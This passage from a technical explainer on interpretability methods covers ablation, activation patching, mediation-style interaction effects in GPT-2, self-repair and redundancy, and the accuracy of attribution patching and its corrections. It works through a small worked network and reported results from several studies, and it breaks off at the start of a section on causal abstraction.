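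Mean ablation sets h₁ to 1/2, a value it never takes on these four inputs, whereas resample ablation always uses a value it does take. But resampling changes h₁ more, as measured by the root-mean-square change. Mean ablation always moves h₁ by 1/2. Resampling moves it by 1 on half of the draws and leaves it unchanged on the rest, which gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.71. This is larger by a factor of √2, and the factor is the same for any activation if the original and resampled inputs are independent.

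Zero may not be a neutral value either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers, and define the dose of a replacement value v as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the activation's values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the partner prompt minus its normal value. A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For h₁, with values of 1 and 0, zero ablation is a dose of −1, so "removing" h₁ is the same as swapping it. For a neuron with a value of 5 on one prompt and 3 on the other, zero ablation of the 5 is a dose of −4, far outside the range between the two. Two researchers who both report removing a neuron may therefore have done very different things to it.

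### Activation patching

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a particular second run. The researcher picks a clean input that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted input that doesn't, here (1, 1) and (0, 0), and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean input and store its activations. The output is 1.
2. Run it on the corrupted input. The output is 0.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite h₁ with its clean value of 1 and let the later layers recompute. The output is now 1.
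4. Calculate how much of the lost output has come back:

recovery = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

The recovery here is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1, so copying one unit restores the output completely. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the output. The score can be above 1 if a patch overshoots the clean output, or below 0 if it moves the corrupted output further from the clean one.

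Causal tracing, a well-known version of this test for language models, corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the numerical codes of the words that name its subject. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about the location of the Space Needle, in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised one. A patch that raised the probability to 0.462 would have a recovery of 0.5. The recovery score becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted outputs are close, because it divides by the difference between them.

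Researchers call this direction denoising. The opposite direction, noising, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. In the small network, noising h₁ sets it to 0 while h₂ stays at 1, and the output stays at 1.

So restoring either h₁ or h₂ is sufficient to restore the output, but neither unit is necessary for keeping it. A researcher who only restored h₁ would report that it controls the output, and one who only corrupted it would report that it is irrelevant. The results are reversed in a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", such as ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where restoring one unit alone doesn't restore the output but corrupting one alone destroys it. The quantity ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂) in the original network passes both tests, because all the information has to go through it.

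Testing each component takes a separate run for every pair of prompts, so researchers with large models often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

### The natural indirect effect

The theory behind patching comes from mediation analysis, which statisticians use to estimate how much of a treatment's effect goes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, they might ask how much of a drug's effect on strokes comes from lowering blood pressure. In patching, changing the input is the treatment and the patched component is the mediator.

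Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output on a when component M has the value it would have on a′. The two patching tests then measure

natural indirect effect (noising): NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure indirect effect (denoising): PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that NIE = PIE + INT, where INT is an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it:

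INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

For h₁, the four outputs, in that order, are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The pure effect is therefore 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the natural effect is 0. The interaction is negative because turning h₁ on adds 1 to the output when h₂ is off and nothing when h₂ is on.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that interactions have been present in every activation patching study. By their own result, this holds for noising but not for denoising, the direction that causal tracing uses. The names can also mislead. What they call the pure indirect effect is Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect. Exchanging the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns each test into the other with its sign reversed. The two tests measure what the component does in different settings, and it is hard to see why either result should count as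 the component's own contribution.

The interaction is hard to avoid in transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. Each component in a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Information can therefore always get past any one component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that when the later layers are smooth,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

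Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, and H̄ is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later layers, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the largest curvature. It is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects add up, as they do when the later layers are linear in that region.

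The small network's ReLU has a corner, so the curvature formula doesn't apply, but the conditions for zero interaction do. With a corrupted input of (0, 0), the results for h₁ are:

| Clean input | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the network never reaches its flat part, so it is linear and the tests give the same result. The interaction appears as the inputs move further apart. In the last row, h₂ is 0 on both inputs, so only h₁ changes.

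### Interactions in GPT-2

The best-studied example in a real language model is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers identified 26 of its 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task, including three "name mover" heads that write the correct name to the output. The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the incorrect one.

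Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the corrupted prompt replaced the names with new ones and repeated none of them. These are four of the heads:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H6 | Suppresses the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
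| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

L9H9 has the largest effect of any head in the denoising test but only the twelfth largest in the noising test. L5H5 has almost no effect in the denoising test, because its contribution depends on other heads that respond to a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. A researcher who kept only the 26 heads with the largest effects would miss several backup heads if they ranked heads by noising, and eight of the nine heads that detect or track the repetition if they ranked them by denoising.

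The two rankings disagree more as the prompts become less alike, as the theory suggests. On a grammar task where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.996. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names was only 0.15.

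A method that works on artificial test cases may still rank components badly in a trained network. Researchers often test their methods on transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into a network with known internal steps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs.

The effect of corrupting several components at once is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. In the small network at (1, 1), the interaction term is the whole effect of corrupting both units, because corrupting either one alone has no effect.

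In GPT-2 small, such terms can make corrupting more heads have a smaller effect. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted, but help slightly when it is intact. Corrupting them therefore raises the logit difference by 1.07 in the first case and lowers it by 1.44 in the second, and neither figure alone describes what they contribute.

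### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing an important component can have little effect on a network's output because later layers can compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. They ablated the layers of their 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's activations with values from 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of the later layers changed. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

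Part of this compensation came from later attention layers, whose contributions grew after the ablation. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less after the ablation. The developers trained this model without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and so encourages it to develop backup components. Dropout, which an earlier theory proposed as the cause, therefore can't explain the compensation in this model.

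Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show that a test can easily miss backup heads. On the name task, removing the three name movers lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

They also prove that measuring single components in the intact network may not distinguish a spare from a useless component. Suppose we add a unit h₃ = x₂ to the small network without connecting its output to anything. At (1, 1), h₂ and h₃ both have a value of 1 and a gradient of 0, and ablating either one leaves the network's output unchanged. But if we first set h₁ to 0, ablating h₂ lowers the output by 1, while ablating h₃ still has no effect.

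Their method measures the effect of ablating each candidate before and after removing a set of main components, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. If we pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact network. Removing the wrong three heads, even ones whose removal did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, which is worse than chance. So a researcher has to know the main components before looking for their backups.

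A negative interaction in ordinary patching doesn't reliably identify backups either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in all four of the backup heads that behave most like name movers, but three of those heads had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. This seems to conflict with the success of Gong and colleagues, but the difference may come from the set-up. One team copied activations from a corrupted prompt and looked at two names, while the other removed the heads' outputs and looked at the scores for every possible next word.

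Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair isn't repair. Suppose a main component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later one always subtracts 30% of whatever the main component adds, for a total of 7. If we ablate the main component, both contributions vanish and the score falls by 7 instead of 10. No part of the network has switched on, but it looks as if something has made up for 3 points of the damage.

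They tested this by changing the dose in steps. A spare that switches on should stay inactive until the main signal is weak enough, whereas a constant counterweight's response should follow a straight line. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components responded measurably to the dose, and straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at others fairly well. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the main signal on. This is good evidence that counterweights exist. The evidence that they explain self-repair in general is weaker, because the test covered one task and the researchers had chosen components that promote or suppress words related to truth.

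The small network needs neither mechanism, because at (1, 1) one unit was already enough.

Testing many combinations of parts and averaging the results is one way to deal with redundancy. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, do this with Shapley values, treating internal parts as the members of the team. In the small network at (1, 1), h₁ has a Shapley value of 1/2, the average of its denoising effect of 1 and its noising effect of 0. They also applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process any given token. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14%, about as much as removing a single top-ranked one. They suggest that many of the 70 are redundant, but the result would be much the same if those experts had little to do with arithmetic.

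### Every patch sufficient, no ablation necessary

A component can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient, even when components don't interact. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for an idealised network whose components each add something to a score, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. Deleting it changes the score by the size of its contribution on one of those inputs, and neither change limits how large the other can be.

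The simplest case has two components and answers "yes" when their sum is positive:

| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Input B | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | No |
| B, with component 1 copied from A | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| B, with component 1 deleted | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | No |
| A, with component 1 copied from B | −1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |

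Copying either component from A changes the answer on B, but deleting either one doesn't. Khemais extends the construction to any larger number of components.

The last row, added here for comparison, shows that the metric is partly responsible. Patching in either direction moves the score by 1.5, so the interaction is zero, but only one of the patches changes the answer. Recording scores as well as answers would reveal this.

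In a small transformer trained on a lookup task, Khemais found that replacing the output of a single layer changed the answer in 85% of cases, with a median recovery of 1.043. After a weight edit removed the signal from that layer, the network still answered 57% of the relevant questions correctly. The contrast is weaker than in the theorem, since the edit did cause errors on the other 43%.

### Size-matched controls

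The damage from an ablation may come from the network's fragility at that point rather than from the loss of what the component computed. In that case, any disturbance of the same size would do as much harm.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers using 50,000 photographs. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a list of numbers to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same numbers at the same place but in a shuffled order, so the disturbance was the same size but no longer matched what the block had computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the control, the damage depends on what the block computed, not just on the size and location of the disturbance.

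They compared MambaVision, which combines attention with a newer kind of block called Mamba, with two networks that use attention alone. The "content share" in the table compares the typical gap between the real ablation and the control with the typical damage. It is 0 if the controls do the same damage as the real ablations, and 1 if the gaps are as large as the damage itself:

| Network | Average loss of accuracy from ablating one block | Content share |
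|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, shuffled and real ablations did almost exactly the same damage on average, so ranking its blocks by ordinary ablation would mostly rank positions in the network by how fragile they are.

The blocks' content still matters. Removing all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled disturbances at the same six places, arranged so that they added up in the same way, lowered it by only 7.8 points. The blocks' content is largely redundant, so its importance appears only when all six are removed.

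The shuffling control has a weakness, because it can put large numbers where the network normally has small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling reduced performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation reduced it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision-T that kept every number in its place but randomly flipped some signs, and it gave nearly the same average result. Comparing ablations with disturbances of equal size seems well worth the extra runs, particularly when the damage is small.

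### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a network stores a fact, it seems natural to edit the fact there. Work on an editing method called ROME used causal tracing to choose where to edit. Averaged over many facts, the tracing results pointed to the MLPs in the early and middle layers, and editing those layers worked well.

Hase and colleagues checked whether the connection holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the recovery from restoring the MLP outputs around a given layer, and separately used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, facts with higher recovery were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers there was no relationship. Across the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained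 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages overstate the result, because ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. These tests left more variation that the layer didn't explain, yet tracing still accounted for at most another 3.2% of the variance. That maximum came from an artificial task that used the same noised prompts as causal tracing.

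The small network shows how this can happen. Take (1, 0) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one. Copying h₁ restores the output and copying h₂ does nothing, so patching correctly locates the information in h₁. But if we want to edit the network to output 1 at (0, 0), we can add 1 to either h₁ or h₂. An edit can work in a unit that didn't hold the information because later layers respond to changes in both units. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar for GPT-J, where an edit in one layer may override what the model has gathered in several others.

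Their result counts against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. It also counts against the common practice of treating a successful edit at the suggested place as confirmation of a localisation claim, since the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere. It doesn't refute the tracing results themselves, because restoring those activations did bring back the right answer. The researchers say we have learned something from causal tracing about where a model carries factual information. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

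### The scope of a patching result

A patching experiment supports a claim about the mean effect of one replacement on one metric over one set of prompts. For L9H9, the claim would be that replacing the head's output with its output from a prompt with new names lowers the logit difference by 0.294 on average over 1,000 prompts. This doesn't show that L9H9 contributes little, since restoring it in the corrupted run had a larger effect than restoring any other head. It also doesn't show which algorithm the head is part of, which requires a test of the algorithm itself.

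The average may also be a poor description of the effect on most individual prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than its mean. Changing the corrupted prompts can also change the conclusion. In the noising test, L5H5 ranks second among the 144 heads when the corrupted prompt introduces new names, but outside the top 26 when it swaps the original two names.

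## Gradient estimates checked against real interventions

Patching each component separately is easy with the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons to patch on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. Patching them one at a time would take that many runs for a single pair of prompts.

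Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one backward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a straight-line approximation to activation patching, though researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune. The estimate is

effect ≈ (new activation − current activation) × gradient

The gradient is computed on the run that the patch would alter. If the activation is a list of numbers, the change in each number is multiplied by its gradient, and the products are added up. Computing the activations takes two forward passes, and computing all the gradients takes one backward pass.

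The method works like multiplying an input by its gradient, and it has the same weakness with saturation. In the small network with two hidden units, let the clean input be (0.75, 0.75) and the corrupted input (0, 0):

| Patch | Gradient | Change in h₁ | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean h₁ into the corrupted run | 1 | +0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted h₁ into the clean run | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

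The second estimate misses the effect because the clean run starts on the flat part of the function.

### The size of the error

Let M(a) be the output as a function of one activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a)δ + ½M″(a)δ² + remainder

The left side is the true effect, and the first term on the right is the estimate from attribution patching. The second term depends on the curvature M″, the rate at which the gradient changes. When the activation is a list of numbers, this term becomes ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives.

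For example, take M(a) = a − a²/2 and move a from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 − a, which is 1 at a = 0, so the estimated effect is 1. The true effect is M(1) − M(0) = 1/2. The second derivative is −1 everywhere, so the second-order term is −1/2. Adding it to the estimate gives exactly 1/2 because the function is quadratic.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn the second term into a warning sign, which they call the reliability score:

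score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

In the example the score is 1/2, because the correction is half as large as the estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is reliable, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. A researcher can calculate the score without running the patch. If we patch in the other direction, from 1 to 0, the gradient at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0, although the true effect is −1/2. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite in such cases.

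The remainder is small if the curvature changes slowly. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path from a to a + δ. The remainder is then at most

∫₀¹ (1 − t) × Lt|δ|³ dt = L|δ|³/6

so halving the change in the activation divides this bound by eight. The assumption excludes functions with corners, and the small network shows why. If we copy h₁ = 1.5 into the run on (0, 0), the estimate is 1.5 but the output rises only to 1. The curvature at the starting point is 0, so the score is 0 and gives no warning. Most language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, but a sharp enough bend some way from the starting point would cause the same trouble.

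### Early checks

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) was one of the first systematic comparisons. It applied the gradient estimate to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Its method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. The paper compared this method with ACDC, an automated search that uses real patches, on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand. Averaged over the tasks, edge attribution patching recovered those circuits better, and it needed far fewer runs.

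Yet attribution patching's scores were poor estimates of the effects of real patches. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the two sets of scores had an R² of only 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit to one set accounted for 27% of the variance in the other. The line's slope of 0.531 doesn't show that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, although Syed and colleagues took it to suggest this. With an R² of 0.27, an ordinary line of best fit has a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets have the same spread. Fitting the line the other way round would give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that attribution patching makes effects look about half as large as they are.

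Their evidence about individual edges is better. They gradually moved the activations of the worst outliers from the clean values to the corrupted ones and found that the output curved away from its initial slope, as a − a²/2 does, so the gradient did overestimate the effect of those edges.

However, a method can recover a circuit just by scoring the circuit's edges above the rest. On the name task in GPT-2 small, only six edges outside the known circuit had a score beyond ±0.25. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so agreement with those circuits isn't the same as agreement with real patches.

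They also point out that attribution patching fails completely when researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence, as some do. This measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unpatched run. In the unpatched run the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too. Attribution patching then estimates zero effect for every component, however much damage the patches would do.

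Kramár and colleagues found two main reasons why attribution patching misses some components with large effects. One is saturated attention. An attention head converts scores for earlier tokens into weights between 0 and 1, and when only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998 and a slope of 0.0025, and a patch lowers the score to −2. The gradient estimate is a fall of 0.02, but the weight actually falls by 0.88. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

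The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose its direct effect on the output is 10 and its indirect effect through later layers is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, so a 10% error in one part makes the component look ten times less important. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one later layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer. The correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

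Kramár and colleagues intended the estimates as a first filter. The researcher then actually patches the components with the largest estimates, which exposes any whose effects the gradient overestimated. Underestimated components are harder to find, so the team also patched random groups of the remaining ones to put a limit on how large a missed effect could be. On Pythia models (a family of open language models) with up to 12 billion parameters, this approach found the most important components with less computation than the other shortcuts they tried. They evaluated how well the estimates ranked the components, not how accurately they predicted the size of each effect.

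When the patches are large, gradient estimates can get even the order of the effects wrong. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, patched the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, using 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. The correlation between estimates and true effects was 0.006. They then replaced the gradient with a modified backward pass that treats certain quantities, such as attention weights, as constants. The correlation rose to 0.956 with no extra passes. An altered gradient can predict these effects better than the correct one because the correct gradient describes a vanishingly small change, and replacing a whole layer's output is a large one.

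### Curvature further down the network

The attention fix in AtP\* deals with a nonlinearity right next to the component. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises further on. Suppose a neuron turns its input z into f(z), and the rest of the network turns f(z) into a score g(f(z)). By the chain rule, the curvature of the score with respect to z is

g″(f(z)) × f′(z)² + g′(f(z)) × f″(z)

f″(z) is the neuron's own curvature, and g″ is the curvature of everything after it. In the small network, h₁ copies x₁, so it has no curvature, but a later ReLU flattens the output and makes it nonlinear in h₁.

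In three language models, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the neuron's own curvature, with a correlation of 0.04 between the two. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, much worse than leaving them uncorrected. However, the correction they describe, ½f″(z)δ², omits the factor g′ that converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the score, so these figures are a somewhat unfair test of local corrections.

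A comparison with AtP\* on Pythia-410M is more convincing. For attention heads, AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and a correction based on the whole network's curvature reduced it to 1.0%. For the inputs to MLP neurons, AtP\* made little difference (35.2% to 33.8%), while the network-wide correction reduced the error to 11.7%. For patches to the neurons' outputs, the error was only about 4% to begin with, and the correction barely changed it.

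The matrix H is too large to write out for a real network, but the correction requires only δᵀHδ. The software calculates the gradient, multiplies it by δ, and differentiates the result, which gives Hδ. Multiplying by δ again gives δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. When δ is large, we can split the correction into K smaller steps, each with its own gradient and curvature. Each step's remainder is at most L|δ/K|³/6, so the total for K steps is at most L|δ|³/(6K²).

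Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five heads with the largest true effects, averaged the errors in the estimates for those heads, and divided by the range of true effects. Here are six of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
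| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction usually works well on the name task. The exception is Pythia-410M, where the patches change the activations so much that one quadratic step overshoots and doubles the error, and even five steps help only a little.

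The results for factual prompts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, applied to the path of a single patch, must equal the patch's true effect if the steps are small enough. But on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, ten steps left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the 40.7% left by the five-step correction. Both methods approximate the same integral, so their similar errors suggest that smooth curvature isn't the main problem on these prompts. There may be sharp bends between the sampled points, or the calculation may not follow exactly the same change that the patch makes.

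The reliability score is useful mainly as a cautious filter. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. This caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. Excluding the components with the smallest effects made the score much more accurate. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the components with a score above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting them all, with 28% of the computation.

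The correction takes less computation if one calculation can cover many components. Zhang and Wang describe computing Hδ once, with δ covering all the components, and reading off each component's share. But that share includes the component's interactions with all the others. Suppose M = a₁a₂ and δ moves both activations from 0 to 1. Changing a₁ alone has no effect on M because a₂ is still 0, and attribution patching correctly gives 0. The shared calculation would add a correction of ½. Calculating each component separately avoids this error, but running the patch itself may then take less computation.

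### Correcting with a few exact measurements

Calculating a separate correction for each component is slow. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that one calculation of Hδ on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, took about as long as 15 real patches. They therefore run real patches instead and use the results to learn about the errors in the estimates they don't check.

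This works only if the errors follow a pattern. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the components with large errors on one set of prompts also had large errors on another. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tended to have the same sign.

For a single prompt, the method has a budget of 256 real patches per layer and works as follows:

1. Calculate the attribution patching estimate for every neuron in the layer.
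2. Patch 64 neurons for real, chosen at random from eight bands that run from the smallest estimates to the largest.
3. Find the median error among the 64, and add it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest remaining estimates, and replace those estimates with the true effects.

A few huge errors distort the mean, so the median works better. If five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.9, the median is −0.01, a sensible adjustment for a typical neuron, but the mean is 0.17. When the researchers took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead of a random sample, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings, because those neurons were not typical of the rest.

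They compared several methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. For the name task, with the total error as a share of the total true effect, the results were:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Real patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step curvature correction for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
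| Sampled correction plus real patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Real patches for every neuron | 0 | 125 |

The five-step correction for 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336, so it has no advantage over the test it is meant to approximate, at least for single neurons in this set-up. The sampled correction is the best of the quick methods. Across three tasks, it reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time for more real patches. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%. But the uncorrected error was below 2% in all three tasks on Gemma, so many researchers could manage without any correction.

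The method can also use real patches from earlier prompts to correct its estimates on new ones. The researchers used 1,600 real patches, spread over 50 prompts, to estimate each attention head's average error, then added that error to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models, without any real patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the patches had favoured heads with large estimates on particular prompts, so the measured errors weren't typical of those heads.

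Learning from earlier prompts also takes a fixed amount of time. Where the correction of averages helped, it would make up for that time after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a study of 100 prompts, the time is better used on real patches.

### When a gradient can stand in for a patch

A gradient is a good substitute for patching when the activation changes little or the output responds to it almost linearly. Kramár and colleagues expect this to hold more often for small components such as neurons than for whole layers, and they recommend ordinary patching for layers. But accuracy doesn't depend only on the component's size. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched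 the attention block's output in each selected layer. The gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5.

For some layers of π0.5, the estimate for swapped directions was close to zero or slightly positive, while the real patch had a strongly negative effect. Leaving out the instructions with swapped directions improved the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which is still poor. Anyone who trusted the method on the second robot after checking it only on the first would have been badly misled. Researchers should therefore run some real patches on the network they are studying, with the same kind of prompts and the same metric, and include randomly chosen components as well as those with large estimates.

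The check should cover both order and size, because an estimate can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose four components all affect the output through the function a − a²/2, and patches move them from 0 by different amounts:

| Change | Estimate | True effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

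The gradient estimates put the first three in the right order, so a researcher could use them to pick the two most important of the three, even though the estimate for the third is twice the true effect. The fourth has the largest estimate but only the third-largest effect, so a big enough change can make the order wrong as well as the size.

The same thing happens in real networks. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects on the name task. But it underestimated the effect of L4H11, a head that detects repeated words, by a factor of 4.4, and ranked it 27th instead of seventh. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th. The ranking can be much less reliable across all the heads in a model than among the top ones. Zhang and Wang report rank correlations as low as 0.35 (Kendall's tau), which means that the estimates put only about two thirds of pairs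 of heads in the right order.

More accurate estimates of effect size don't guarantee a more accurate ranking either. Zhang and colleagues also tried learning from approximate curvature instead of real patches. In one setting, this reduced the average error by 11%, but the share of the ten most important heads it identified fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

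## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Patching a component, or estimating the effect from a gradient, can show that the component affects the output. Researchers often also want to know how the network computes its answer. Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both procedures always give the same total and differ only in the intermediate sum, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them.

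### Translating between network and algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction gives a standard for such claims. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, and requires interventions on the algorithm to have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. The researcher has to supply two maps, which Asiaee writes as

τ: network states → values of the algorithm's variables

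ω: interventions on the algorithm → interventions on the network

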